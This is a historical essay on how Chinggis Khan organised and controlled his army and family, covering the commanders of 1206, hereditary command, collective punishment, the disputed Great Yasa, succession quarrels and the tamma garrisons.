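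Relatives of the khan's wives also held commands in the army he left at his death. A list of its left wing printed in *Indian Antiquary Vol 13* (1884) includes five Onggirat chiefs who led their own people. Two were brothers of Börte and the others were her cousins. A Tatar commander in the same list was an uncle of the khan's two Tatar wives, Yisügen and Yisüi. The Tatars had been nearly wiped out in 1202, and his nieces' marriages probably contributed a good deal to both his survival and his promotion.

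### Sorting the 88 commanders

We can estimate how typical such cases were by comparing the list of 1206 (§202) with the people whom the *Secret History* places in Temüjin's camp in the 1180s (§§120–124) and in later episodes. The result is approximate because two men may share a name, or one man's name may be spelled in two ways.

| Group | Commanders | Thousands | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Temüjin when the nobles first made him khan | 24 | 24 | Bo'orchu, Jelme, Sübe'etei, Degei, Güchügür |
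| Foster-brothers, and Mönglik with his son Tolun | 6 | 6 | Shigi Qutuqu, Boroqul, Güchü |
| Sons-in-law with an ordinary thousand | 5 | 5 | Chigü |
| Rulers of allied peoples, also in-laws | 3 | 10 | Alchi, Butu, Alaqush |
| Others whose arrival the text describes | 11 | 11 | Muqali, Jebe, Jürchedei, Badai, Kishiliq, Naya'a |
| Men known by little more than a name | 39 | 39 | Megetü, Maral |
| Total | 88 | 95 | |

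The categories overlap. Butu was both an early follower and an in-law, and Önggür, counted in the first group, was the khan's cousin. Mönglik appears beside the foster-brothers because he was probably the second husband of the khan's mother.

Skrynnikova finds that 28 of the commanders had taken part in Temüjin's first enthronement, close to the 25 in the table once Butu is added. Kychanov (1993), in *Кешиктены Чингис-хана*, a Russian article on the guard, reports that Hsiao counted 28 of the khan's companions and guards among the 88 commanders and noted that several of the other commanders were their brothers. The two groups of 28 can't be identical, since Muqali, Boroqul and Jebe were companions who joined after the first enthronement.

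On either count, personal followers made up about a third of the commanders. Foster-kin, in-laws and allied rulers came to 14 men, or 16 per cent, but held 22 per cent of the thousands. Some of the 39 obscure names may belong to able herders whom nobody told stories about, and others to heads of small followings whom the khan thought it wiser to keep in place. Without knowing how many were of each kind, we can't say whether most of his officers rose by merit.

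Few commanders on the list came from the families that had previously led the plateau. It includes no sons of Toghrul, Tayang or Jamuqa. It also omits the khan's brothers, who received shares of people instead of ordinary commands. Commands of thousands went mainly to men the khan knew personally or had tied to his family.

### "The offspring of your offspring"

In his speeches of 1206, Chinggis Khan repeatedly promised that a reward would pass to "the offspring of your offspring". Inheritance thus began alongside promotion, and in some cases came before it. Narin To'oril received the Negüs as his dead father's son, and Quyildar's family received an allowance in his place.

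The promise was useful in a war where a companion could easily die before his lord had anything to give him. A man would take greater risks if he knew his children would have the reward. Men like Degei had no lineage to look after their sons, so a hereditary thousand gave them security that the older noble families already had. The khan may also have thought it fair, since he was leaving his own sons an empire that these men had helped him win.

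Inherited command became a problem in the next generation. Chinggis Khan had chosen Jebe and Sübe'etei after seeing what they could do, but he couldn't choose their grandsons that way. The ban on changing units made the problem worse because it also tied herders to the heir.

By the time of the army list in *Indian Antiquary*, the brothers Ketei and Bujir led the Uru'ut, who made up four units of a thousand, the number promised to Jürchedei in 1206. According to the *Yuan shi*, Ketei was Jürchedei's son. Muqali's title passed to his son Boru in 1223 and then to a grandson. Command of the guard companies was also hereditary, according to the *Yuan shi*. *Reexamination of Chinese Sources on the Kesig or Imperial Guard* (Hung 2003) tests the *Yuan shi*'s account of the guard against other documents.

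Some men who inherited command were able generals. Sübe'etei's son Uriyangqadai conquered Yunnan in the 1250s, and his grandson Aju was one of the leading commanders in Kublai's conquest of the Song. Tsutsumi's *元代華北のモンゴル軍団長の家系* traces seven families, including Sübe'etei's, through the Mongol corps stationed in northern China. None was a family of powerful tribal chiefs, and many descended from a man with a personal tie to Chinggis Khan. One family was Naiman and another Tangut. Chinggis Khan's promotions had therefore replaced much of the old elite with a new one, whose members then inherited their positions much as the old lords had.

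Jebe's family is a less successful example. About ninety years after Jebe shot Chinggis Khan's horse, Ghazan gave a descendant named Sülemish 5,000 horsemen and the command of a tümen. This seems to be the same Sülemish who rebelled against Ghazan in Anatolia in 1298. If so, he rebelled shortly after Ghazan had enlarged his family's command.

### What checks remained

Chinggis Khan kept the right to remove commanders. According to another of the sayings in Rashid al-Din, if a leader of ten could not keep his ten in order, the khan would punish him along with his wife and children and choose a new leader from the same ten. The same applied to commanders of hundreds, thousands and tümens. When his son-in-law Toquchar plundered towns in Khwarazm that Chinggis Khan had wanted left alone, the khan first meant to execute him, but then reprimanded him and took away his command (§257).

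Chinggis Khan also kept the command of campaigns separate from the command of households. Jebe and Sübe'etei each commanded only a thousand households in 1206, but in 1220 he sent them after the shah of Khwarazm with 30,000 men, according to Juvaini. The men borrowed from other commanders were supposed to go home afterwards. He could therefore give the largest armies to his best generals without taking households away from the families of mediocre commanders. An heir with little ability could stay at home and send his quota of soldiers.

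Later khans continued to promote outsiders. Jones's tables list favours in which Möngke made a man named Sali a commander for bravery in battle, and Ghazan gave his Persian minister Sa'd al-Din a thousand Mongol troops as a reward for taking care of the country. But the long list consists largely of gifts, pardons and offices for people who had submitted, and these individual cases don't show that ordinary Mongol soldiers still had much chance of commanding a thousand.

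In China the Mongols made military service hereditary for soldiers as well as officers. Ha's *Taming the Army* (2024) traces the system's rise and fall under the Yuan and the Ming. Kychanov reports that if the commander of a thousand or a tümen fell in battle, his heir took over his post and rank, but not if the commander died a natural death or moved to another office. The version of this rule in the *Yuan shi*'s account of Kublai's army also let the heir of a man who died of illness serve one grade lower. Both versions favoured the heirs of men who died in battle and took no account of the heirs' ability. According to the *Yuan shi*, the government soon gave up the rule, and officers of every rank then passed on their posts unless they had lost them through some offence.

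## Collective punishment and the disputed law code

Chinggis Khan could replace a bad commander, but he couldn't see what every rider did in a battle. According to Carpini, the Mongols made the men of each ten answer for one another with their lives. The fullest version of his account, which Dawson (1966) prints in *Mission to Asia*, gives four rules:

- If one or more men of a ten run away, all ten die.
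- If a whole ten runs away, the rest of the hundred die, unless they run too.
- If one or more men charge boldly, the rest of the ten die if they don't follow.
- If the enemy captures one or more men of a ten, the others die if they don't rescue them.

The second rule is doubtful. Hildinger's translation, *The Story of the Mongols Whom We Call the Tartars* (1996), says that "all of them are killed" if ten flee and the rest of the hundred do not, and "them" could mean only the ten who fled. That reading makes more sense as military law, since under Dawson's version the Mongols would execute ninety men for holding their ground. A shorter version of Carpini's text, *History of the Mongols*, doesn't mention the hundred. All three versions exempt a force that retreats together.

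### Watching and running

Suppose a rider has a one in five chance of dying if he fights, and a one in two chance that his own side will catch and kill him if he runs. He will stay if he thinks clearly, but he may panic. If the army punished only him, his comrades would have little reason to stop him, and a friend might even help. Under Carpini's first rule, the army would also kill the other nine if he fled, so they all had reason to watch him. They could do so easily because they shared his tent and knew the state of his horses. Two or three friends could not slip away quietly either, since any of the others could save his own life by reporting them.

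Once one man has escaped, the same rule gives the other nine a reason to follow. They face certain death if they return to a commander who applies it, but only a one in two chance of death if they run. On Dawson's reading, the ninety other men of the hundred then face the same choice. The rule makes a first desertion less likely, but if one happens, it could lead to the loss of all hundred men.

The nine could also say that the missing man had died fighting, and none of them had any reason to contradict the story. Their commander might prefer not to ask, because if he executed nine good soldiers for one man's flight, he would lose ten men instead of one.

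The rule about charging let the boldest man commit all ten to a charge, whether or not it was sensible. Following the rule about captives could lose more men than it saved, but a rider who knew that nine others had to come for him could take greater risks.

The exemption for a general retreat suited the way the Mongols fought. Carpini says that they rode up, shot three or four arrows and went back to their own line if the enemy held, often to draw him into an ambush. Their commanders could not forbid men to turn away from the enemy, so they needed a way to tell a manoeuvre from a panic, and it was easy to see whether a unit had turned together.

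### How often did the Mongols carry out the penalty?

Carpini, who saw the Mongol court in peacetime, is the main witness for collective punishment, but he describes no actual case of it. In the legend of the army's founding that Simon of Saint-Quentin tells, a man who disobeys the leader of his small group is put to death, but only he is punished.

Two battles suggest that large units could flee without being executed for it. In 1221 Jalal al-Din, the son of the shah of Khwarazm, routed a Mongol army under Shigi Qutuqu at Parwan, in what is now Afghanistan. According to Rashid al-Din, Chinggis Khan only remarked that Qutuqu had been used to winning and would be more careful in future. According to Carpini, the Mongols in Hungary in 1241 were so afraid that they began to flee. Batu, a grandson of Chinggis Khan, drew his sword and told them that nobody would escape if they ran. In this account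 he talks about the danger from the enemy and a prophecy of Chinggis Khan, but not the law against flight.

High commanders also seem to have received light punishments. Onon says that a commander faced punishment if carelessness killed one of his men, and that a troop leader was executed on the spot for leaving a wounded man behind, but he gives no source for either rule. In his one example, Batu only reprimanded Sübe'etei, his second-in-command, after about twenty Mongols died in Hungary because rafts arrived late.

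This difference is explicit in the *Secret History*. When the khan sent Sübe'etei after the surviving Merkit, he ordered the men to spare their horses and not to hunt more than they needed. Sübe'etei was to send back offenders whom the khan knew personally and behead the rest on the spot (§199). The Song envoy Peng Daya also writes that, instead of executing an offender, a commander could put him among the shock troops and pardon him after three or four turns there. For the lightest offences, a man lost half his property.

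Commanders therefore had a good deal of choice, and probably threatened the full collective penalty much more often than they carried it out. We can't be sure, because chroniclers took little interest in ordinary soldiers and could easily have left out the execution of ten herders.

### Orders for a single campaign

The earliest dated order to the army is the one against stopping for booty in the Tatar war of 1202 (§153). Under the same order, riders driven back by the enemy had to return to the place from which they had charged, and Temüjin would behead anyone who did not. Like Carpini's exemption forty years later, this allowed men to fall back as long as they stayed together.

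The ban on plundering dealt with a similar conflict between one man and the group. A rider who stopped to round up horses kept them, while everyone ran the risk that the Tatars would rally. Temüjin's promise to share out the booty afterwards was as important as the ban, because a man who rode past a herd gave up animals he could have taken and had to trust Temüjin to give him a share later.

Temüjin sent Jebe and Qubilai to confiscate the booty that Altan, Quchar and Daritai had taken before the victory, but he did not punish the three further, probably because they led followings of their own and could leave, as they soon did. By the 1240s, according to the shorter version of Carpini, a man who ran to plunder before the victory was put to death without mercy. If he is right, the penalty had risen from confiscation to death, at a time when the khans had much less to fear from an offended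 lord.

During Chinggis Khan's war against the Tumat, the forest people who had killed Boroqul, a commander invented a penalty for one march. Onon dates the campaign to 1207, but Rashid al-Din puts it in 1217. The khan gave the army to Dörbei, known as the Fierce, and told him to keep it under strict control. Dörbei left a small force on the main route and took his best men along a track made by wild animals. He had each man carry ten rods, for beating any soldier who lost heart, along with axes, adzes, saws and chisels to cut a way through the trees (§240). They climbed a mountain and came down on the Tumat during a feast.

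Beating suited this march better than execution because Dörbei needed every man to keep cutting and climbing. The soldiers carried the sticks for their own punishment, which must have reminded them of the threat all day.

### What the Great Yasa was supposed to contain

The *Secret History* calls the order of 1202 a *jasaq*. It uses the same word for the harsh rule of Gürbesü, a Naiman queen (§189), so any ruler could issue one. Persian and Arabic writers turned the word into *yasa*. Many modern books describe a "Great Yasa", a written law code that Chinggis Khan is supposed to have proclaimed at the quriltai of 1206.

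Juvaini gives the most important description of such a text. He says that Chinggis Khan made a rule for every occasion and a penalty for every crime, and had them written on rolls called the Great Book of Yasas. The chief princes kept the rolls in their treasuries and brought them out when a new khan took the throne, a great army set off or they met to discuss affairs of state. Juvaini doesn't claim to have read them. In a passage that Fan includes, he adds that many of the ordinances agree with Islamic law, a point that a Muslim official serving pagan rulers had good reason to make.

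The encyclopedist al-Umari, who died in 1349, and the fifteenth-century historian al-Maqrizi gave longer lists. Both wrote in Arabic in the Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria.

| Writer | What the yasa contained | How the writer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Carpini, 1240s | No one may take the throne unless the princes elect him; no peace with a people that has not submitted | People at the Mongol court told him; he admits that there were many other laws he did not know |
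| Juvaini, 1250s | The hunt, the army, the post stations, taxes and equal treatment of religions | He visited Mongolia and served Mongol governors |
| Rashid al-Din, early 1300s | Rules and customs of kingship that Chinggis Khan "set in order" | He used court records and questioned a Mongol nobleman, Bolad |
| Al-Umari, 1300s | A list of crimes punishable by death, including offences against steppe taboos | He used Juvaini and other material of doubtful origin |
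| Al-Maqrizi, 1400s | Death for adultery, sorcery, a third bankruptcy, and urinating in water or ashes | He said that an acquaintance had seen a copy in a Baghdad library |

Al-Maqrizi's list still circulates as the code itself, although no copy of any such code survives. Salem Press publishes a *Great Yasa of Chinggis Khan* labelled "The Full Text", and its opening clauses come from al-Maqrizi.

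### From a code to a collection of orders

Aigle's *Mongol Law versus Islamic Law* traces the modern belief in the code to Pétis de la Croix, an interpreter to Louis XIV, whose history of Chinggis Khan appeared in 1710. He listed twenty-two laws from sources of very different ages and claimed that the khan proclaimed them in 1206, which is not in any reliable medieval source. Later scholars added to the list. In 1937 the legal historian Valentin Riasanovsky printed thirty-six "fragments", most of them from al-Maqrizi.

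In 1971 the historian David Ayalon showed that al-Maqrizi had copied al-Umari without saying so, and had not used his supposed informant. Al-Umari had drawn on Juvaini, so scholars who thought they had several independent sources for the code had little more than one. Al-Maqrizi wanted to accuse the sultan's chamberlains of judging Muslims by pagan law, so he presented what al-Umari had called Mongol customs as laws, using phrases such as "Genghis Khan made a law".

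Ayalon still believed that a written code had existed, but David Morgan questioned this in 1986. He pointed out that the *Secret History*'s account of Shigi Qutuqu's appointment as judge (§203) mentions a register of decisions but no written laws, and that the oldest Persian references to the yasa are few and vague. He thought historians began to imagine a code only around the middle of the fourteenth century.

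De Rachewiltz went back to the Mongolian and Chinese evidence in 1996 and took a position between the two. He thought Chinggis Khan had laid down a body of lasting laws, chiefly about government and the army, but not a complete legal code. Events after the khan's death support this. When Ögedei became khan in 1229, the princes brought out his father's yasas, confirmed them and declared that no one could alter them. According to *Yāsā* (2013), by the historian Peter Jackson in the Encyclopaedia Iranica, many had begun as rulings on particular occasions and now became permanent. Ögedei added yasas of his own, and Güyük confirmed these along with Chinggis Khan's at his own accession in 1246. That year Güyük also summoned the pope to hear "every command that there is of the yasa".

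Aigle accepts that the khans issued binding orders, or *jasaq*, but separates these from *yosun*, customs whose authority came from long practice rather than a ruler's proclamation. She argues that Muslim writers confused the two and so included taboos about washing and about slaughtering animals in the yasa. She notes that Carpini and the Chinese sources distinguish orders from customs.

Jackson doubts that Juvaini and Rashid al-Din were confused, since Juvaini had been to Mongolia and Rashid al-Din had learned from Bolad. He suggests that the Mongols may sometimes have enforced custom as law. Juvaini's stories about Muslims who got into trouble for slaughtering sheep in their own way all take place near Ögedei's court, where people feared that an angry spirit might harm the khan. Kublai banned the Muslim method of slaughtering animals in China in 1280 but dropped the ban in 1287. Jackson's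 explanation fits this uneven enforcement better than confusion does, because an offence punished near the khan could be ignored in a distant city.

By the fourteenth century the yasa had become an authority that people could invoke without quoting it. Ghazan praised it at the start of a decree that gave Mongol soldiers in Iran land to live on, although Chinggis Khan had paid his armies in booty. In Central Asia, rebels overthrew the khan Tarmashirin in 1334, saying he had broken the yasa. According to the traveller Ibn Battuta, he had neglected to visit the eastern part of his lands and hold a yearly quriltai there. Pochekaev (2016), in *Chinggis Khan's Great Yasa in the Mongol Empire and Chinggisid States*, asks whether the yasa was a legal code or an ideal of "law and order". In these two cases it looks more like an ideal.

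### Did the army need a code?

A growing collection of orders fits the evidence best of the three possibilities. Chinggis Khan certainly gave binding orders, many of them about the army, and his successors treated them as law. By the 1230s at the latest, the Mongols also had a chief judge and written registers. Written orders are plausible too, since the khan's scribes were using the Uighur script well before he died. But there is no good evidence for a single text dating from 1206, and nobody can reconstruct a fixed list of its clauses.

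The army's discipline doesn't seem to have depended on a written law code. Temüjin gave the booty order in 1202, before he had a scribe, and won his decisive victories on the plateau before the supposed code of 1206. Few riders could read, and the rolls Juvaini describes were kept in the princes' treasuries. A soldier learned the rules from his leader of ten, or by watching what happened to someone who broke them. Even in the guard, commanders announced the penalty for missing a turn of duty each time the companies changed over.

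A written text was more useful to the princes than to the soldiers. While Chinggis Khan lived, anyone unsure of his orders could ask him. After he died in 1227, his sons and grandsons had to agree on what he had ordered, and Ögedei's transfer of the Suldus troops led to a quarrel over what Chinggis Khan had put in writing.

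## Challenges from a shaman, brothers and sons

By 1206 Chinggis Khan had a strong hold on his commanders but a much weaker one on his own family. He could dismiss a commander of a thousand, keep the man's son in the guard and give the households to someone else. His brothers and sons had people of their own, and any of them might claim his place if he weakened or died. Three of the worst quarrels in the *Secret History* after the quriltai began in the ruling family or the household closest to it, and the army's rules did little to settle them.

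### Qasar's arrest

Mönglik, the old retainer who received a seat of honour in 1206, had seven sons, one of them a shaman known as Teb Tenggeri, roughly "most heavenly". Juvaini had heard that the shaman went naked into the mountains in the coldest weather, came back saying that God had given the earth to Temüjin, and chose the title Chinggis Khan for him. The khan therefore owed some of his authority to a man who could later announce that Heaven preferred someone else. Teb Tenggeri may also have been the khan's stepbrother. Jones notes that Rashid al-Din reports that the khan's mother, Hö'elün, married Mönglik at her son's wish, though the *Secret History* mentions no such marriage.

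Some time after the quriltai, the seven brothers beat up the khan's brother Qasar (§244). Chinggis Khan was already angry about something else and only mocked Qasar for losing. Qasar stayed away for three days. Teb Tenggeri then told the khan that he had received two messages from Heaven, one that Temüjin would rule the people and another that Qasar would, and advised him to strike first. Chinggis Khan rode out that night, tied Qasar's sleeves, took his hat and belt, and began to question him.

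Two of the foundlings Hö'elün had raised told her what was happening. She travelled all night in a cart drawn by a white camel, arrived at sunrise and untied Qasar herself. Then she bared her breasts, reminded the khan that both had fed there, and said that he could no longer bear the sight of Qasar now that Qasar's arrows had finished off his enemies. The khan said he was ashamed and withdrew. But he secretly took people away from Qasar until only 1,400 of the 4,000 were left. Hö'elün found out, and according to the *Secret History* this hastened her death. Jebke, the officer whom the khan had placed beside Qasar, fled to the forests near Lake Baikal.

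Rashid al-Din's figures support the story that Chinggis cut Qasar's troops, since they give Qasar far fewer soldiers than Temüge or their nephew Alchidai. The khan also had older reasons to distrust Qasar. Qasar had hidden Tatars from the killing of 1202, and Atwood describes the two brothers as estranged at the time of Baljuna.

Qasar was a danger to the khan because they had the same parents and a shaman had now said Heaven might favour him. Taking Qasar's people changed neither of these things, and even with all 4,000 of them he could not have beaten the khan's army.

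### The death of Teb Tenggeri

People of many origins now gathered around the shaman, including some from the khan's own camp and some who belonged to the khan's youngest brother, Temüge, also known as Otchigin (§245). Temüge sent a man to ask for his people back. Teb Tenggeri beat the messenger and made him walk home with his saddle on his back. When Temüge went himself, the seven brothers surrounded him and forced him to kneel behind the shaman and apologize.

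Early the next morning Temüge came weeping into the khan's tent, where Chinggis Khan and Börte were still in bed. Before her husband could speak, Börte asked how men who treated his grown brothers like this would ever let her little sons rule once he had fallen like an old tree. Her eldest son was in his twenties by then, so the speech is probably embellished, but she was right to worry that even if the khan could manage Teb Tenggeri, his heirs might not be able to.

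Chinggis Khan told Temüge to deal with the shaman Teb Tenggeri as he liked. When Mönglik arrived with his sons, Temüge took the shaman by the collar and challenged him to wrestle, and the khan sent them outside. Three strong men waiting there broke the shaman's back. Temüge came back in and complained that his opponent was lying down and refusing to fight. Mönglik understood and wept. Mönglik's other six sons blocked the door and rolled up their sleeves. The khan ordered them aside and got out, and his quiverbearers and day guards closed around him.

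Chinggis Khan had a tent put up over Teb Tenggeri's body. Three nights later the body had gone, supposedly through the smoke hole, and the khan announced that Heaven had stopped loving Teb Tenggeri because he had beaten and slandered the khan's brothers (§246). This explained how a man so close to Heaven could die in such a way, and it meant that Chinggis Khan was now interpreting Heaven's will himself. He told Mönglik that he would have treated the family like Jamuqa and Altan if he had known what they were like, but he kept an earlier promise to spare Mönglik.

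Atwood dates Teb Tenggeri's death to around 1210. In Juvaini's shorter version, Teb Tenggeri gathers followers, begins to want power for himself and dies when a prince throws him to the ground at a banquet. The two accounts differ in details, but in both he gathers followers and dies the same way.

### Why people could still change lords

By then the khan had counted his people and shared them out. Juvaini, writing in the 1250s, reports a ban on leaving one's unit but doesn't date it, so it may be later than the quarrel. Nobody in the story takes the dispute over Temüge's people to Shigi Qutuqu or consults his register of shares, which is another reason to think his judgeship and the register both came after 1206.

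The ban also depended on enforcement. An ordinary commander who took in runaways had to fear the khan, but the khan had just shown everyone that he listened to Teb Tenggeri by arresting Qasar. A herder who moved to the shaman's camp might reasonably have thought he was moving closer to the khan.

The way the family had shared out its people may have made the conflict worse. Hö'elün and Temüge had held their people jointly, and she had probably just died. If Mönglik was her widower, his sons may have believed that some of those people should now be theirs. No source records this, but it would explain why the shaman drew followers from Temüge in particular.

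### Choosing an heir

The khan had still not named an heir in 1219. Before the march against Khwarazm, according to the *Secret History*, his Tatar wife Yisüi asked him which of his sons would rule after him, and he admitted nobody else had dared to raise the matter (§254). Mongol custom was unclear. Juvaini thought the youngest son inherited, but Atwood finds no consistent pattern of this kind in the ruling family. The people in this scene assume that the eldest should succeed unless there is a strong reason against him.

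The khan asked Jochi, his eldest, to speak first. Chaghadai, the second son, broke in to ask how they could let a Merkit bastard rule them. According to an annotation at World History Commons, the Merkit had held Börte captive for several months, and she gave birth to Jochi shortly after her rescue, though Chinggis Khan always treated him as a son. Jochi seized Chaghadai by the collar and challenged him to shoot and wrestle. Bo'orchu and Muqali pulled them apart while the khan sat in silence.

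Kökö Chos, whom the khan had appointed to advise Chaghadai, answered him that Börte had not run off to a lover but had been caught up in a war, and that she had gone hungry to feed her sons. The khan then forbade Chaghadai to speak of Jochi like that again. Chaghadai proposed Ögedei, the third son, because he was steady, and Jochi agreed (§255).

Jones compares this with the nobles' choice of Temüjin in the 1180s, when his senior relatives may also have failed to agree on one of themselves. In 1219, however, the rivals' father, Chinggis, was still alive and could hold them to the choice. He told Jochi and Chaghadai that the earth was wide and that he would give them separate lands. He warned them of what had happened to Altan and Quchar, who had broken their word to him, and gave them some of those men's descendants as a reminder.

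Chinggis Khan did choose Ögedei, but there is good reason to doubt some of the conversation. Ögedei wonders what will happen if his descendants are so worthless that an ox would not eat them wrapped in grass, nor a dog wrapped in fat. The khan replies that someone good will surely be born among the khan's own descendants. In Rashid al-Din's version of the saying, the throne stays with Ögedei's family even if they are that worthless. Atwood thinks that this version was the original, a slogan of Ögedei's supporters, and that their opponents rewrote it after Möngke took the throne in 1251.

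Later writers found the insult to Jochi embarrassing. Rashid al-Din remarks that Tolui's family never repeated it, but his text has blanks where the words about Jochi's parentage should be. The *Altan tobchi*, a seventeenth-century Mongolian chronicle, copies the passages before and after the quarrel but omits the quarrel itself. De Rachewiltz took the omission as evidence that the scene was a later addition to the *Secret History*. Atwood's explanation, that a copyist dropped it out of shame, seems better, because the chronicle keeps other passages that nobody could have written before 1246.

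### A field matter

The next generation quarrelled during the invasion of Russia and the western steppe, which began in 1236. Batu, Jochi's son, held a feast and drank first because he was the eldest prince there. Güyük, Ögedei's son, and Büri, a grandson of Chaghadai, walked out. According to Batu's message to Ögedei, Büri compared Batu to an old woman with a beard, Güyük wanted to beat him, and Harqasun, a commander's son, suggested tying a wooden tail to him (§275). The quarrel between Temüjin and Sacha's family had also begun over the order of serving drinks.

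Ögedei was furious and refused to see Güyük. He threatened to send him to climb city walls until his fingernails wore away (§276). His advisers reminded him of Chinggis Khan's rule that matters of the field should be settled in the field and matters of the home at home. Ögedei agreed that this was a field matter. He left Batu to deal with Güyük and Harqasun, and Chaghadai to deal with Büri (§277).

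The rule made sense for an army months away from its khan, but it worked badly here. Batu, the injured party, would have to punish the khan's son, while Chaghadai would judge his own grandson. Ögedei avoided a decision that would have offended one branch of the family or another.

The scene at Ögedei's court probably never took place. Atwood points out that Güyük received the order to return only in the winter of 1240–41, and had reached only the Emil river, in what is now northern Xinjiang, when he heard that his father was dead. Rashid al-Din dates Büri's offence to Möngke's reign, when Möngke sent Büri to Batu's court for execution. Harqasun died early in the same reign, after the executioners stuffed his mouth with stones. Atwood allows that the insults may have been real and from the 1230s, but the author could describe them as crimes much more safely once Büri and Harqasun were dead.

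Batu and Güyük hated each other. Güyük became khan in 1246, and two years later he moved west with an army. Rashid al-Din says that Sorqaqtani, Möngke's mother, warned Batu to be ready. Güyük died on the way, and Batu then used his position as senior prince to put Möngke on the throne.

### A history written for the winners

If Atwood's date is right, the *Secret History* was written for the family that had just won these disputes. It tells embarrassing stories about Jochi, Chaghadai and Ögedei and their descendants Batu, Güyük and Büri, but none about Tolui or his son Möngke. In the scene of 1219 Tolui promises to stay beside Ögedei and remind him of whatever he forgets. Later he gives his life to save Ögedei from an illness. But Jones notes that Tolui may have used his regency, between his father's death in 1227 and Ögedei's enthronement in 1229, to try for the throne himself.

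The author also included unflattering material, however, such as Chinggis Khan's readiness to believe slander about Qasar and the insults to Batu, who was then alive, powerful and an ally of Möngke. The *Shengwu qinzheng lu*, which Kublai's court produced later, leaves out every discreditable story on Atwood's list. The quarrels are therefore easier to believe than the author's division of blame, and the speeches that predict who will deserve the throne are the least believable.

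### No judge above the princes

Chinggis Khan could discipline his family while he lived. Rashid al-Din says he punished Temüge for joining a hunting ring late. When Jochi, Chaghadai and Ögedei kept all the spoils of a captured city in Khwarazm for themselves, he refused to see them for three days, until his companions calmed him down (§260). Muqali appears among these companions, although he was in northern China at the time, so the author must have arranged at least part of this scene.

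This system depended on the khan himself. He kept commanders obedient by holding their sons in his guard, but he could hardly threaten to kill a prince's sons, who were his own grandsons or nephews. He could move a commander to another post, but he had given the princes their people as hereditary shares. The ban on changing units even strengthened the princes, because their followers could not leave them. The family also had no fixed rule of succession and no judge whom all its branches had to obey.

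Ögedei reigned for twelve years without any known serious challenge, so an agreed heir could hold the family together for a time. But when Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke both claimed the throne and fought a civil war from 1260 to 1264. Both were sons of Tolui, whose branch the *Secret History* presents as the loyal one.

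## Garrison armies and the use of conquered soldiers

By 1260, when Kublai and Ariq Böke went to war over the throne, large Mongol armies lived permanently in China, Iran and Afghanistan, months of travel from the khan. Many of their soldiers came from conquered peoples with no tie to the steppe. To build these armies, the Mongols either took a few men from each of many units to form a new garrison army, called a *tamma*, or left a foreign force whole under its own officers and supervised it.

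### Muqali's army in China

In 1217 Chinggis Khan handed the war against the Jin to Muqali and gave him a banner with nine streamers to show that he acted in the khan's place. Muqali's steppe troops came mainly from the Jalayir, Onggirat, Ikires, Uru'ut and Mangqut. The *Shengwu qinzheng lu* adds ten thousand Önggüt, bringing the total to about 23,000 horsemen. Most of them rode with their own people, except for a unit of 3,000 men called the Qushaqul, a name Rashid al-Din explains as "two out of every ten". At that rate, the khan would have drawn them from about 15,000 men.

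Muqali also had Kitan and Jurchen troops. Matsuda (1992), in *On the Ho-nan Mongol Army*, notes that a Mongol named Üyer led the Kitans and a Kitan named Toqan led the Jurchens, so neither people had a commander of its own. Toqan's men seem to have been largely Chinese, so "Jurchen" may have meant any subject of the Jin state. At lower levels, Chinese officers such as Liu Bolin, who had defected early in the war, kept command of the men they brought with them and received ranks in the decimal system. By the time Muqali died in 1223, he had far more Chinese soldiers than Mongols.

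Nobody inherited Muqali's whole position. After his son Boru died in 1228, Muqali's grandson became "prince of state", a general sent against Korea received the title "acting emperor", and a third man took over Muqali's provincial government in China.

### How the Mongols raised a tamma

According to Rashid al-Din, the khan raised a tamma by taking a quota of men from every thousand and every hundred and sending them to garrison a region. This meant that no commander of a thousand lost his whole unit and no lord led his own people to the frontier. The word tamma probably comes from a Chinese term for a mounted scout.

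Matsuda estimates the sizes of four such armies, formed between 1228 and 1230. They went to Iran, Korea, the Kashmir frontier and northern China, and by his estimates had 140,000 men in total. That is more than the 129,000 Rashid al-Din gives for the whole army of 1227, probably because the estimates are too high and because the armies contained many foreigners. The army in Iran, for instance, included Uighurs, Turkmens and men from the oases of Kashgar and Kucha.

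The commanders Chormaqan in Iran, Sariqtai in Korea, and Ta'achar and Temütei in China were quiverbearers, not princes, and neither Ta'achar nor Temütei had led an army before. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Čormāgūn* derives an epithet given to Chormaqan in the *Secret History* (§260) from a term for a hereditary servant. The khan entrusted distant armies to men who owed their position to his household.

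Historians disagree about who started the tamma garrisons. The *Yuan shi* calls Muqali's army a tamma, and Fan accepts the label, but Matsuda thinks later writers applied the term in hindsight. He dates the first tammas to the two years after Chinggis Khan's death, when the princes were carrying out his last instructions. Ögedei, however, counted the garrisons among his own achievements (§281). Chinggis Khan may have had the idea, but his successors built most of the system.

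### Chormaqan in Iran, and the force in Korea

Chormaqan had asked Chinggis Khan for permission to attack Baghdad, but according to HistoryNet his army set out only nine years later. In 1231 he forced Jalal al-Din, the last ruler of Khwarazm, to flee to his death. He then settled his army on the pastures of Azerbaijan and imposed Mongol rule on Armenia and Georgia. Ögedei ordered him to stay there as commander of the tamma and to send gold, brocade, pearls, horses, camels and mules every year (§274).

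The Armenian writer Grigor of Akner says that Chormaqan wanted peace and farming, while two fellow commanders wanted more destruction, and that God killed the two overnight. Kitagawa's study of the campaigns of Chormaqan's army, *チョルマガン・タマチ軍の対外活動* (1996), cites a note in an Armenian manuscript of 1248 that also records a dispute over policy between Chormaqan and two colleagues. The quarrel was therefore probably real, whatever happened to his opponents.

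In the east, Ögedei left garrison troops and overseers in the former Jin cities (§273). In the *Secret History*, he also orders a commander named Yisüder to remain as tamma in the lands of the Jurchens and Koreans, in support of an earlier general, Jalayirtai (§274). Korean records date both men to the 1250s, so the passage seems to place a later arrangement in Ögedei's reign. This is hard to reconcile with Atwood's dating of the *Secret History* to 1252, unless someone added the names later. The general in Korea in Ögedei's time was Sariqtai, whom a Korean defender killed in 1232. Mongol armies had to keep returning to Korea until 1259.

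### Two administrations or one?

After the conquest of the Russian lands, Ögedei placed *daruqachin*, overseers who represented the khan, and *tammachin* over the conquered peoples (§274). Ostrowski (1998), in *The tamma and the dual-administrative structure of the Mongol empire*, argues that the two offices formed parallel administrations, one civil and one military. He compares them with the paired civil and military governors that Chinese dynasties had used for centuries, sometimes with a third official to keep the balance.

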